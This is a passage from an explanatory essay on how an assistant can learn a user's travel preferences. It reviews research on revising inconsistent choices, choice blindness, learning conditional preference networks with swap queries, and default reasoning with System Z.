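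Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. The original analysis treated every conflict as independent, which gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms with many test questions. After correcting for this as far as the data allowed, they found only two axioms, property α and transitivity, that people favoured over their opposites when revising their choices. The data were inconclusive for "same question, same choice" because only 5% of participants had selected the opposite rule.

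They then tested property α again in a preregistered online study with 451 people. The effect appeared again but was much smaller. On average, people changed their choices to resolve 21% of their conflicts with the axiom, compared with 7% of their conflicts with its opposite. However, 51% had selected the opposite rule, up from 12% in the laboratory, which suggests that many didn't understand the rules or weren't paying close attention.

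Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the axioms that people didn't favour. People may reject them even on reflection, or the axioms may be so complex that people can't see a violation even when someone points it out. Either could explain why someone leaves a conflict in place. Maya's conflict is easier to understand because it involves only a train, a plane and two trips. Her answer should therefore be more informative than one about mixed lotteries.

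### Contradictions between descriptions

An assistant can also point out a conflict without mentioning any rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. Each investment determined how much they could spend every year from age 65. The same investments appeared in up to seven formats.

For example, one plan gave a 50% chance of $150,000 a year and a 50% chance of a second gamble, in which $108,000 and $52,000 were equally likely. Another format described the same plan in one step, as a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The odds are identical, but when students chose between this plan and a riskier one, the share picking one of the two rose from 25% in the first format to 43% in the second.

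The program then showed students pairs of their own choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could say which one better represented their preference. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or reverse both. If their choices formed a circle, the program let them rank the options or decline to.

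Students resolved 46.0% of the inconsistencies between formats and 72.9% of the circles. About half of the pairs they saw were already consistent, and they changed only 1.9% of those, so the invitation to reconsider wasn't enough by itself to make them revise. These figures come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible cases, and circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

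Benjamin and colleagues also asked people for their reasons, which correspond closely to the explanations for Maya's conflict:

- *After a revision.* In 45.7% of cases, students said that they had made a mistake at first. In 38.4%, answering the questions had changed what they wanted. In 9.4%, some of the options were equally good to them.
- *After keeping different choices.* In 56.8% of cases, students said that the situations were different enough. In 24.9%, some of the options were equally good to them.

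So even when the students revised a choice, they said the original was a mistake less than half the time. An assistant that deletes Maya's earlier choice as an error whenever she revises it would often delete a preference she really had at the time.

One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently in the same decision if they had first turned down a safe income to reach it. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. For those students, giving up the safe income may have made the two situations different, as turning down the mountains did for Maurice. If so, the description of the outcome should include what they gave up.

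### When choices and reasons disagree

A person's choice can also conflict with the reason they give for it. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studies such conflicts in a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The survey's 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their support for each one. Four annotators labelled the 3,229 explanations with the values each one expressed.

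The aim was to rank five values for each person: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Liscio and colleagues compared five methods:

- *Choices only.* A table lists the values that each policy serves. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to policies that serve it.
- *Reasons only.* A value's score is the number of times the person mentioned it.
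- *Reasons as tie-breakers.* The method ranks values by choices and uses reasons only to separate values with equal scores.
- *Reasons over choices.* If someone explains their support for a policy with one value, the method stops counting that policy's points towards any value that the choices had ranked higher.
- *Reasons across policies.* If someone gives one value as the reason for a first policy and another value for a second, each of the two values counts only for the policy where the person mentioned it.

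Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the municipality taking the lead, citing leadership, and 40 to residents acting for themselves, citing self-determination. The table links all five values to both policies, so every value scores 100 based on choices alone. Comparing reasons across policies lowers leadership to 60 and self-determination to 40, which puts the two values the participant mentioned below the three they didn't. But if the method that favours reasons over choices is applied next, it reduces the other three values to zero, leaving leadership first and self-determination second.

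This may be why comparing reasons across policies did slightly worse than choices alone when used by itself, but worked well in sequence with the other methods. Dealing with the inconsistencies improved the estimates. Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When they agreed, the combined sequence matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did.

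The size of the improvement is less certain. The choices-only method was easy to beat because the table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so the method ranked cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for everyone. Using reasons alone did almost as well as the combined sequence. The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

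### Asking the people whose reasons and choices diverge

When a person's choice conflicts with the reason they gave for it, a language model may have misinterpreted the explanation, or the person may have chosen something that doesn't fit their stated values. The system should correct its interpretation in the first case, and it can give the person a chance to reconsider in the second.

Not everyone in a large survey will answer further questions, so Liscio and colleagues proposed a system for choosing whom to ask. It ranks each person's values once from choices alone and once from reasons alone, then contacts the people whose two rankings differ most. The distance between the rankings increases by 2 for each pair of values in opposite order and by 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. Five values form ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

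They simulated this strategy with the survey data. They first trained a language model to label explanations using data from 10% of the participants, then added the annotators' labels for another 5% in each of five rounds. The strategy did no better than picking participants at random or picking the explanations for which the model's predictions were least certain. With about 30% of the explanations, all three approaches were nearly as accurate as training on all the data.

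The distance doesn't separate disagreement from missing information. Suppose someone's choices give a ranking without ties, but their explanations mention none of the five values. All ten pairs of values are then tied in the ranking from explanations but not in the ranking from choices, which gives a distance of 10. The average distance in the survey was 8.0, so this person would seem to be in more conflict than average, although their explanations don't contradict their choices. In the simulation, the strategy did tend to select people who had written fewer explanations than average.

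Maya's assistant could make the same error if it treated a booking without an explanation as a conflict. A better rule would count a conflict only when her choices and her reasons rank the same two options in opposite orders. The simulation also tested only half of the idea, because the annotators' labels could correct misreadings but couldn't show what people would do if asked to reconsider.

### Is the revised choice the true preference?

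Both experiments with revisions rest on the assumption that people's revised choices are closer to what they really want, because they know more when they revise. But people may also revise to avoid looking inconsistent.

Benjamin and colleagues identify two ways their own program may have encouraged this. It told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in a second, which hints at an error, and the researchers recommend "and" instead. It also gave the same options the same labels in every format, which may have suggested that the choices should match. Very few students said they had answered as they thought the researchers wanted, but people may not notice or admit doing this.

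In an experiment by Breig and Feldman, which Benjamin and colleagues review, people could change some of their earlier choices without any hint that they had made a mistake. Their consistency with standard decision theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on a scale with a maximum of 1. So some of the movement towards consistency doesn't depend on pointing out a conflict.

Benjamin and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that revision brings people closer to stable preferences. If it does, revised choices should agree across the two sessions more often than first choices. Revised choices matched 72.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 68.1% for first choices. (Most students saw different amounts of money in the second session, which lowers both figures.) Students became much more consistent during the first session, with the average number of circles per student falling from 1.1 to 0.1,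 but the average was back at 0.8 when the second session began.

A revision is therefore evidence about Maya's preferences, and the assistant should give it an error rate like any other answer. After the July booking, the assistant put the probability of a slip at 68%. Suppose it now asks whether she stands by the flight. She would withdraw it 90% of the time if it was a slip, but she would also withdraw a real preference 30% of the time to seem consistent. If she withdraws it, the probability of a slip rises to 86%. It would rise to 95% if she withdrew real preferences only 10% of the time. If she stands by the flight, the probability of a slip falls to 23%.

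Under these assumptions, if Maya stands by the flight, that is stronger evidence than if she withdraws it, because she is resisting the pressure to withdraw. But if she is tired from answering several questions, she may keep both choices just to be finished, so the assistant should ask about one conflict at a time.

### Defending choices that nobody made

When the assistant asks Maya why she flew, it also tells her that she chose to fly. If that is wrong, her answer may hide the error. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. For three pairs per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

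Participants noticed 11% of these swaps at once and another 9% when they rated the faces. They claimed to have noticed another 13% when the experimenter asked about the study at the end. In most of the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

The false belief also affected later choices. When participants saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap, and 56.6% of the time after a swap. After swaps they hadn't noticed, they repeated it 43.8% of the time, so they more often picked the face they had first rejected.

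Choice blindness also occurs in the judgements that developers use to train language models. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts, and each had four choices swapped. Thirty-nine of them noticed none of the swaps, so at least 78% of all swaps went unnoticed. Some of these people still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so an explanation can contain traces of the real preference even when the person accepts the wrong record of their choice.

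Other researchers dispute how often people fail to notice that their choices have been swapped. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people's pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, which suggests that many notice but hesitate to speak up. Participants in such experiments usually aren't told to report errors, and when the swap is done well, they have little reason to suspect one. Silence is still a problem for an assistant, because if Maya notices the mistake and says nothing, the false record stays in the model.

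It is also unclear how far the effect on preferences extends. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political statements in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, whereas an earlier Swedish study had found one. People were less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about survey answers could make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

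Maya would probably notice a ticket to the airport more readily than a swapped photograph of a stranger, because she has to act on the ticket. She is less likely to remember why she chose one departure over another six months ago. The assistant can reduce the risk by showing her the original message, "Can I have the 9:15 instead?", before mentioning a flight, and by asking what she meant before asking why.

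Even when the record is correct, Maya may have just made up the reason she gives. If she says she flew because the trains are too hot in July, the assistant can treat this as a hypothesis and ask what she would choose for a future trip on a hot day in September. If she invented the reason to defend the July booking, it is unlikely to predict her answer.

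## Finding the circumstance that separates two conflicting choices

The assistant can avoid invented reasons by asking Maya what she would choose on particular trips and working out the reason from her answers, rather than asking her for it.

Suppose the July flight was a slip. Maya's first two bookings still conflict, and she stands by both. She took the train alone for a short work trip in winter, and the plane with the children for a long holiday in summer. Any of the four recorded circumstances could explain the difference.

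### Preferences that depend on other features

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, gives each feature of an outcome a table that ranks the feature's possible values. If the ranking depends on other features, those are the feature's parents, and the table has one row for each combination of their values. If distance is what matters to Maya, part of her CP-net looks like this:

| Feature | Parent | When | Preference |
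| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mode of travel | distance | short trip | train over plane |
| mode of travel | distance | long trip | plane over train |
| ticket | none | always | refundable over non-refundable |

Each row applies "all else being equal". The first row ranks the train above the plane for any short trip, as long as the ticket and all the circumstances are the same for both. It covers eight of Maya's 16 situations and the second row covers the other eight, so together they fill the 14 gaps her bookings left.

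The rows don't rank every pair of options. On a short trip, a refundable train ticket is best and a non-refundable flight is worst. But the CP-net doesn't rank a non-refundable train ticket against a refundable flight because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, separate rankings of the mode of travel and the ticket type imply nothing about trade-offs between them. The weighted sums used with the Bradley-Terry model would resolve these trade-offs, but the assistant would first have to learn the weights.

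Boutilier and colleagues ask the user to name the parents of each feature. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) point out in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* that a system usually doesn't know the parents in advance. A recommender system may describe products by thousands of features, but only a few of them affect a given user's preferences. To explain Maya's conflicting choices, the system has to find a parent of "mode of travel".

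### Halving the list of candidates

The assistant can find a parent by asking about trips that combine circumstances from both bookings. It first asks about a trip that has the purpose and distance of the work trip and the company and season of the holiday:

| | Purpose | Distance | Company | Season | Maya's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first booking | work | short | alone | winter | train |
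| question 1 | work | short | with children | summer | train |
| question 2 | holiday | short | with children | summer | train |
| second booking | holiday | long | with children | summer | plane |

Maya says she would take the train. She flew on the holiday, and this trip differs from it only in purpose and distance, so at least one of those two must matter. The assistant then changes the purpose to match the holiday's, and she still says "train". The trip now differs from the holiday only in distance, so distance matters, and the assistant needed only two questions to find this among four circumstances.

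This always works because the first trip can be turned into the second by changing one circumstance at a time. Maya takes the train on the first trip and the plane on the second, so her choice must switch at some step, and the circumstance that changed at that step matters to her. The assistant asks about the trip halfway through these changes, and her answer shows which half contains a switch. Each question halves the number of candidates, so 16 circumstances take four questions and 1,000 take ten, while checking the 1,000 in order could take 999.

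Every question in the search is a swap query, since Maya compares the same trip by train and by plane. Koriche and Zanuttini use only swap queries, citing consumer research which found that people can meaningfully compare options that differ in very few features. Maya has to imagine the trip, but she doesn't have to know why she would choose the train or the plane.

### Turning corrections into rules

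Koriche and Zanuttini build a complete learning algorithm around this search. The algorithm starts with an empty CP-net and changes it whenever the user's behaviour contradicts it.

Their example is Susan, a scientist whose household robot lays out her clothes for formal evenings. An outfit has six items (coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes), each in two versions. Susan prefers a black jacket and black trousers. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white one if they differ. So far, the robot knows only her jacket preference. Susan is always in a hurry, so if she dislikes an outfit, she changes a single item and leaves.

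1. On the first evening, the white trousers are in the wash. The robot lays out the black jacket, the black trousers and a white shirt, and Susan changes the shirt for the red one. No rule covers shirts yet, so the robot adds "red over white" and stores the outfit together with the rule.
2. On the next evening, the black trousers are in the wash. The robot follows its new rule and lays out the red shirt with the white trousers, but Susan changes it for the white shirt. This contradicts the rule, so the choice of shirt must depend on another item.
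3. The next morning, the robot searches between the two outfits. It asks which shirt Susan would want with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second. She says white, so the trousers or the shoes must matter. It then asks about the same outfit with the trousers from the first evening, and she says red, so the trousers matter.
4. The robot splits the rule in two: red over white with black trousers, and white over red with white trousers.

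The robot uses the stored outfits to split a rule correctly. When it finds a new parent, it looks up which version of that item Susan was wearing when it learned each rule, and adds that version to the rule.

The algorithm also handles cases where the user has no preference. If the robot's rule ranks two shirts but Susan can't rank them in some outfit, the rule is too broad, and the same search finds an item that limits it.

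The robot's rules are still incomplete, because the choice of shirt also depends on the jacket. It won't discover this until the black jacket is in the wash. If it then lays out the white jacket with the black trousers, it will follow its rule and choose a red shirt, which Susan will replace with the white one. A second search identifies the jacket as the relevant difference. Both stored outfits included the black jacket, so the robot adds "with a black jacket" to the two existing rules and creates a third, which selects a white shirt for a white jacket with black trousers. It still has no rule for a white jacket with white trousers, and will need another correction to get one.

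### How many questions the algorithm needs

Koriche and Zanuttini prove limits on both the questions and the corrections. Let n be the number of features and e the number of dependencies, meaning links from a parent to the feature that depends on it. Each search takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ swap queries, where the brackets mean rounding up, and always finds a new parent. The total is therefore at most

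e⌈log₂ n⌉

Each correction reveals either a new rule or a new parent, so the number of corrections can't exceed the number of rules plus the number of dependencies. Susan's preferences have six rules (one for the jacket, one for the trousers and four for the shirt) and two dependencies, so the robot needs at most eight corrections and 2 × 3 = 6 swap queries. Features that don't matter to the user add very few queries. If Susan's wardrobe had 1,000 features and her preferences were the same, the robot would still need at most eight corrections, and only 2 × 10 = 20 swap queries.

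These limits apply to acyclic CP-nets, in which no chain of dependencies leads from a feature back to itself. Maya's conflict meets this condition because the distance of a trip doesn't depend on how she travels.

### Why corrections alone can take too long

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that, without swap queries, no algorithm can learn every acyclic CP-net from a number of corrections that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

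The proof imagines an adversary who decides which of the model's errors to reveal and always reveals the least informative one. Say an assistant records 1,023 yes-or-no circumstances, which makes 1,024 features with the mode of travel. Maya flies only when ten particular circumstances all hold, and the assistant doesn't know which ten. There are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Each time the assistant proposes a model, the adversary has one of two replies:

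- *The model never predicts a flight.* The adversary reveals that Maya flew on a trip where all 1,023 circumstances held. Every possible set of ten predicts this, so the assistant can't rule out any of them.
- *The model predicts a flight when certain circumstances hold.* The adversary reveals that Maya took the train on a trip where those circumstances held and almost no others did. This rules out only the sets of ten that lie entirely within the few that held.

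The second reply reveals so little because the model can't use many circumstances at once. A table with a row for every combination of 20 circumstances has about a million rows. Any 20 circumstances contain only 184,756 sets of ten, so the correction eliminates about one possibility in 2 × 10¹⁸. After a million corrections, nearly all the possibilities would remain. The adversary doesn't have to pick the ten in advance, since it only has to stay consistent with one of the remaining sets.

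Swap queries defeat the adversary because they let the assistant choose the trip. The assistant needs at most 10 × 10 = 100 swap queries to find the ten circumstances. It also needs up to about a thousand corrections, but only because a table with ten parents has 1,024 rows to fill.

Corrections are a model of passive learning because the assistant doesn't arrange the choices that contradict it. In the formal version, the learner presents its whole CP-net and the user either accepts it or gives a counterexample. Koriche and Zanuttini describe two ways to get counterexamples without asking. A program with a file of past choices can search it for one that its model gets wrong. A program that watches the user can predict each choice and wait for a mistake. Neither will make more mistakes than the number of counterexamples the algorithm needs in the worst case. The negative result also applies,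 so a program that only watches can't guarantee that it will make only a reasonable number of mistakes.

Real users don't choose their trips to hide their preferences from an assistant. *Ceteris paribus preference elicitation with predictive guarantees*, a 2009 paper by Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, shows that if the comparisons a program is given meet certain conditions, it can learn a CP-net that predicts new choices accurately. According to Koriche and Zanuttini, the program's running time grows with n^k, where k is the largest number of parents any feature has. This is manageable if Maya's choice depends on one or two circumstances, but becomes impractical by ten.

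### Learning without corrections

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that an assistant can rely on getting counterexamples. No customer could check a whole CP-net for errors. Waiting for mistakes doesn't match normal use either, because a shop or an assistant tries to find the best product, not to predict the user's preference between any two. Similarly, Maya corrects only the bookings she sees, so her assistant can keep a wrong rule about winter holidays for years if she never takes one.

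Their own algorithms use only swap queries. The simplest one assumes that each feature has at most one parent. For each feature, it starts with two test questions, one in which all the other features have their first value and one in which they all have their second. If the answers agree, the feature has no parent. If they differ, a binary search finds the parent. Maya's two bookings form such a pair of tests, since they differ in every circumstance. So if at most one circumstance matters to her, the assistant can learn exactly when she prefers each mode of travel from the two bookings and two questions.

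For n features with two values each, this takes at most 2n + e·log₂ n questions if the user has a preference in every situation. Alanazi and colleagues also prove that every method sometimes needs at least 2n questions, so theirs is close to the best possible.

But the number of questions now grows with the number of features, including those the user doesn't care about. Suppose there are 1,000 features, of which 20 matter, with ten dependencies among them and at most one parent each. A second algorithm by Koriche and Zanuttini, designed for this case, needs at most 180 swap queries and 20 corrections. The version by Alanazi and colleagues that allows for missing preferences may need about 4,200 swap queries. Without corrections, this growth is unavoidable, because an assistant can find out that a user has no preferences only by asking about every feature.

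Alanazi and colleagues also found an error in the older paper. Koriche and Zanuttini had calculated a minimum number of queries for any algorithm and concluded that theirs was close to it, but they assumed CP-nets with more rules than an acyclic one can have. If seven features are ordered so that parents come before their children, the first can have no parents, the second at most one, and the seventh at most six, which allows at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 rules. The mistake matters only when features have many parents, and it doesn't affect the limits on what the algorithm needs. Alanazi and colleagues still consider the algorithm near-optimal under the corrected minimum.

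### When more than one circumstance matters

A search finds one circumstance that matters, but there may be others. Suppose Maya flies only on long trips in summer. She would give the same two answers as before, because both questions were about short trips, and the assistant would again conclude, correctly, that distance matters. But the rule "plane for long trips" would be wrong in winter.

The order in which the assistant changes the circumstances determines which one it finds first. If it had first asked about a long holiday alone in winter, and then about a long holiday with the children in winter, this Maya would have said "train" both times, and the assistant would have found the season instead.

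One more question can reveal the problem: "For a long work trip, alone, in winter, would you take the train or a plane?" This trip was the first gap in the assistant's model, and it is the best test of the new rule because it shares only its distance with the family holiday. If Maya says "train", something other than distance matters too. The assistant then searches between these two long trips, which differ in three circumstances, and needs at most two more questions to find that the season matters.

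If Maya says "plane", distance is the only circumstance that matters, assuming her choice depends on at most two. On short trips, the assistant has seen each of the other circumstances take both values without changing her choice. On long trips, it has now seen them all change at once, also without changing her choice. These answers don't rule out a preference that depends on three circumstances. For example, Maya could have given the same answers if she flies on all long trips except work trips in summer.

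Alanazi and colleagues extend this kind of check to any number of parents. If a feature can have up to k parents, their algorithm starts with a set of test questions in which every combination of values of any k other features appears at least once. After each search, it groups the answers by the values of the parents found so far and looks for disagreements within each group. A disagreement means another parent is missing. When every feature has two values, this takes at least 2^k test questions per feature, so in practice the assistant has to decide how many parents it thinks each of Maya's preferences might have.

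### Missing circumstances and unlikely trips

The search can go wrong if the real reason isn't one of the recorded circumstances. Perhaps Maya flew to her holiday because she had an airline voucher that was about to expire. None of the assistant's questions mentions a voucher, so she says "train" both times, just as she would if distance had been the reason, and the assistant concludes that distance matters.

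The assistant can catch this error by asking about the holiday using only the circumstances it has recorded: "For a long holiday with the children, in summer, would you take the train or a plane?" If she says "train", the description is missing the reason she flew, and the assistant should ask what was different about that trip. It makes sense to ask the holiday question before the search, because the search relies on the two trips, as described, leading to different choices.

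An unrecorded reason does less damage if it usually coincides with a recorded circumstance. If Maya flies when she travels with the children because they bring a lot of luggage, the search will identify the children as the reason. The assistant will then book correctly, except on the rare trips when the children bring little luggage.

Mixed trips can also be unrealistic. The assistant's first question was about a work trip with the children, and few people take their children to see a client. Maya might refuse to answer, or imagine some special occasion that changes her choice. Fortunately, the search works with any order of changes, so the assistant can choose one that avoids odd combinations. It could start with a long work trip, alone, in summer:

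- *If she says "plane"*, distance or season matters. A long work trip, alone, in winter shows which.
- *If she says "train"*, purpose or company matters. A long holiday, alone, in summer shows which.

Maya might take any of these trips. If every order includes an impossible trip, two of the circumstances probably always occur together. In that case, the assistant often doesn't need to separate them, because no future booking will depend on which one matters.

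### When some of the answers are wrong

Binary search relies on every answer being correct. If Maya says "plane" to the first question by mistake, the assistant rules out purpose and distance, one of which is the true reason. When it then asks about a short work trip, alone, in summer, she correctly says "train", and the assistant wrongly concludes that the children are the reason. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is 81% with two questions and 35% with ten.

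The assistant can guard against mistaken answers by updating the probability of each circumstance instead of ruling any out. Suppose exactly one of the four circumstances matters, each is equally likely at the start, and 10% of answers are wrong. After Maya's two "train" answers, distance has a probability of 88%, purpose has 10%, and company and season have about 1% each. If she then says "plane" for the long work trip alone in winter, distance rises to 98.5%, so the question that checks for a second circumstance also guards against mistakes.

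This calculation treats each error as independent, but Maya may give the same wrong answer every time she hears a question. Alanazi and colleagues study this harder case, in which asking again is useless. They ask about similar trips, each differing from the original in one circumstance, and accept the majority answer. With ten circumstances of which at most one matters, each trip has ten such neighbours, and at least nine of them have the same correct answer as the original. The majority is then right even if Maya is wrong about three of the ten. If she skips questions but never answers wrongly, the method works even when she skips seven.

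The method can take up to ten questions for every one in the original search, which few travellers would accept. It also needs many circumstances that don't matter. With Maya's four circumstances, it can't tolerate even one wrong answer among the neighbours. If her choice could depend on all four at once, each rule would cover just one trip, so one persistent error would make it impossible to learn her preferences exactly.

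In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*, Labernia, Yger and colleagues (2018) learn a single CP-net from several users who disagree with one another. Their algorithm searches systematically for the features that affect a preference, and it treats a feature's rules as reliable only once it has found enough swaps that support them. They tested it on artificial and real data.

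*Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that learns a CP-net from a stream of observed choices, some of which are wrong. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the CP-net again describes a group, and the errors are individual users' departures from the group's preferences. The algorithm uses measures from information theory to estimate which dependency would improve the model most. Before changing the model, it applies the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

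Both methods let a program tolerate contradictions without explaining each one. That suits a company with many customers, but it doesn't show whether a particular customer made a mistake or had a reason for choosing differently. Both methods can also need a lot of data. If Maya flew on 70% of her long trips, the assistant would need to observe 38 such trips before it could use the Hoeffding bound to conclude with 95% confidence that she flies on more than half of them.

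## Asking which choice is the default and when the exception applies

The assistant searched between Maya's two bookings and found that her choice depends on distance, so it has one rule for short trips and another for long ones. Together the rules cover all 16 situations in its model, but it can apply them only if it knows how far she is going. Suppose her employer is planning a team meeting and will announce the city next week. The employer offers everyone either a rail pass or a flight voucher, but the offer ends tonight and the assistant can't reach Maya before then. It can't use either rule, because it doesn't know whether the trip is short or long.

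New circumstances raise a similar problem. If Maya gets a dog, the assistant has never seen her travel with one, so it has to decide whether its old rules still apply. In both cases it needs to know the default, which is the preference it acts on when it knows of no special circumstance, and the exceptions, which are the preferences that override the default when a stated circumstance holds.

### Two questions and their answers

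The assistant can identify Maya's default by asking, "If all I know is that you're going on a trip, should I choose the train or the plane?" It can then identify the exception by asking, "When should I choose the other one?"

| Question | Maya's answer | Change to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which is the default? | "The train" | "Trip: train" becomes the default and "long trip: plane" the exception |
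| | "The plane" | "Trip: plane" becomes the default and "short trip: train" the exception |
| | "Neither, it depends" | There is no default, and the assistant has to find out the distance before it acts |
| | "Neither, get something I can exchange" | A third option becomes the default and both rules become exceptions |
| When does the other apply? | "On long trips" | The exception stays as it is |
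| | "When the train takes over five hours" | Travel time replaces distance, if it fits the trips on record |
| | "On long trips, but not in winter" | The exception gets an exception of its own |
| | "Never, that flight was a one-off" | The assistant deletes the exception |

Maya's bookings can't show whether her default is train or plane. The rules "trip: train, except long trips" and "trip: plane, except short trips" predict the same choice whenever the distance is known, and Maya knew the distance every time she booked.

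"Neither" can mean two things, so the assistant should ask Maya which she means. If she wants something she can exchange, that may be the best default even though she would never choose it once she knew the city. Similarly, the express train had the smallest maximum regret although it was rarely the best option. If she says that it depends, she is declining to give a default, and the assistant should wait or ask about the distance. If it can't do either, minimizing regret is a reasonable fallback.

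People may not think of an exception until they see a case that calls for one. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) illustrates this with an invented conversation. A person says that all humans have a right to life, but also supports the death penalty. When the program points out the contradiction, the person narrows the rule to all humans except those who have taken a life. Maya's assistant could do the same by showing her a past trip for which her new rule gives the wrong choice.

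### Conclusions that new information can withdraw

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) treats conclusions drawn from defaults as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, learning more never removes a conclusion. *Using Non-Monotonic Logics to Create a Dynamic Framework* (Wolff, 2023) gives the example of someone who swims every Wednesday. On a Wednesday, a program can conclude that the person will swim that day, but it has to withdraw the conclusion if new information shows that the pool is closed.

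Reiter writes a default as a rule with three parts:

prerequisite : justification / consequent

If the prerequisite holds and nothing known contradicts the justification, the program draws the consequent as its conclusion. Maya's two rules are

- trip : train / train
- long trip : plane / plane

For the team meeting, the assistant can't show that the trip is long, so only the general rule for trips applies, and it chooses the rail pass. This is convenient, but an assistant that never looks up distances will never apply the exception. It should therefore check relevant circumstances whenever that is easy, and rely on the default only when it isn't.

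If the meeting is far away, the prerequisites of both rules hold. Maya can't take both the train and the plane, so whichever rule the assistant applies first blocks the other. Reiter's logic then allows two sets of conclusions, one with the train and one with the plane, and provides no way to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that default rules can produce several mutually inconsistent sets of conclusions, or none.

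Someone could repair the general rule by changing its justification to "train, and the trip is not long", but they would have to edit it again for every new exception. *Preferences and Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemela and Truszczynski, 2008) describes two ways to settle such conflicts. A program can work out from the rules which one is more specific, or someone can rank the rules explicitly.

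### System Z

System Z, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1990, works out the ranking from the rules. A rule gets rank 0 if some situation follows it without breaking any other rule. The method then sets the rank 0 rules aside and tests the remaining ones against each other in the same way. Those that pass get rank 1, and so on.

A short trip by train follows "trip: train" and breaks no rule, so "trip: train" gets rank 0. A long trip by plane follows "long trip: plane" but breaks "trip: train", because a long trip is still a trip. "Long trip: plane" therefore passes only in the next round, when it is the only rule left, and gets rank 1.

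Situations get ranks too, and a lower rank is better. A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other situation has a rank one more than that of the highest-ranked rule it breaks.

| Situation | Rule it breaks | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| short trip by train | none | 0 |
| short trip by plane | "trip: train" | 1 |
| long trip by plane | "trip: train" | 1 |
| long trip by train | "long trip: plane" | 2 |

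On a long trip, the plane has rank 1 and the train rank 2, so the assistant books the plane, as the more specific rule requires. If the assistant doesn't know the distance, it chooses the train, because the best of the four situations is a short trip by train.

System Z also handles trips with a dog. Boutilier applies the method to preferences and shows why this takes an extra assumption. If a robot is told only to paint blemished parts, it doesn't follow logically that it should paint a blemished part bound for a particular warehouse, since that warehouse could be an exception. In the same way, nothing about a trip with a dog follows from "trip: train". System Z fills this gap by giving every situation the best rank that the rules allow. Maya's rules don't mention dogs, so bringing one changes no ranks, and she still gets the train on short trips and the plane on long ones.

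Tan and Pearl argued that indifference should be the default instead. Boutilier replied that this would add requirements the user never stated. If Maya asked only for a train, any train should do. Still, the assistant is only assuming that the dog makes no difference, and Maya's first trip with the dog would be a good time to check.

### When neither rule is more specific

Suppose one of the children has started getting airsick, and Maya adds the rule "trip with children: train". Her next trip with them is long, so one rule selects the plane and another selects the train. Neither rule is more specific, because many long trips don't include the children and many trips with the children are short. Her flight last summer doesn't show which rule should take priority, since she booked it before adding the new one.

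System Z picks the plane anyway. "Trip with children: train" has rank 0, because a short train trip with the children breaks no rule, while "long trip: plane" still has rank 1. Flying with the children breaks only rules of rank 0, so System Z prefers it to taking the train, which breaks a rule of rank 1. But "long trip: plane" has the higher rank because it conflicts with "trip: train", which has nothing to do with children. If Maya had declined to give a default, the assistant would have only the rules about long trips and children. Both would have rank 0, and the plane and train would tie.

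The assistant should treat this trip as undecided and ask, "On a long trip with the children, should I choose the train or the plane?" If Maya says "train", it adds "long trip with children: train". This rule conflicts with "long trip: plane" and gets rank 2, so it overrides that rule. If she says "plane", the new rule gets rank 1 and confirms the ranking that System Z had produced by accident. If she says it depends, the assistant leaves the priority undecided and asks again on the next such trip.

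It can detect these questions by comparing rules in pairs. It needs to ask which rule takes priority if the two rules lead to different choices, both conditions can hold at once, and neither condition includes the other. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, so it makes sense to wait to ask about a pair until Maya plans a trip that both rules cover.

Exceptions can have exceptions. Boutilier's example is a user who prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the urn is empty and coffee would take a while. Late at night, the same user wants coffee despite the wait. System Z gives these rules ranks 0, 1 and 2, so the most specific rule that applies always takes precedence.

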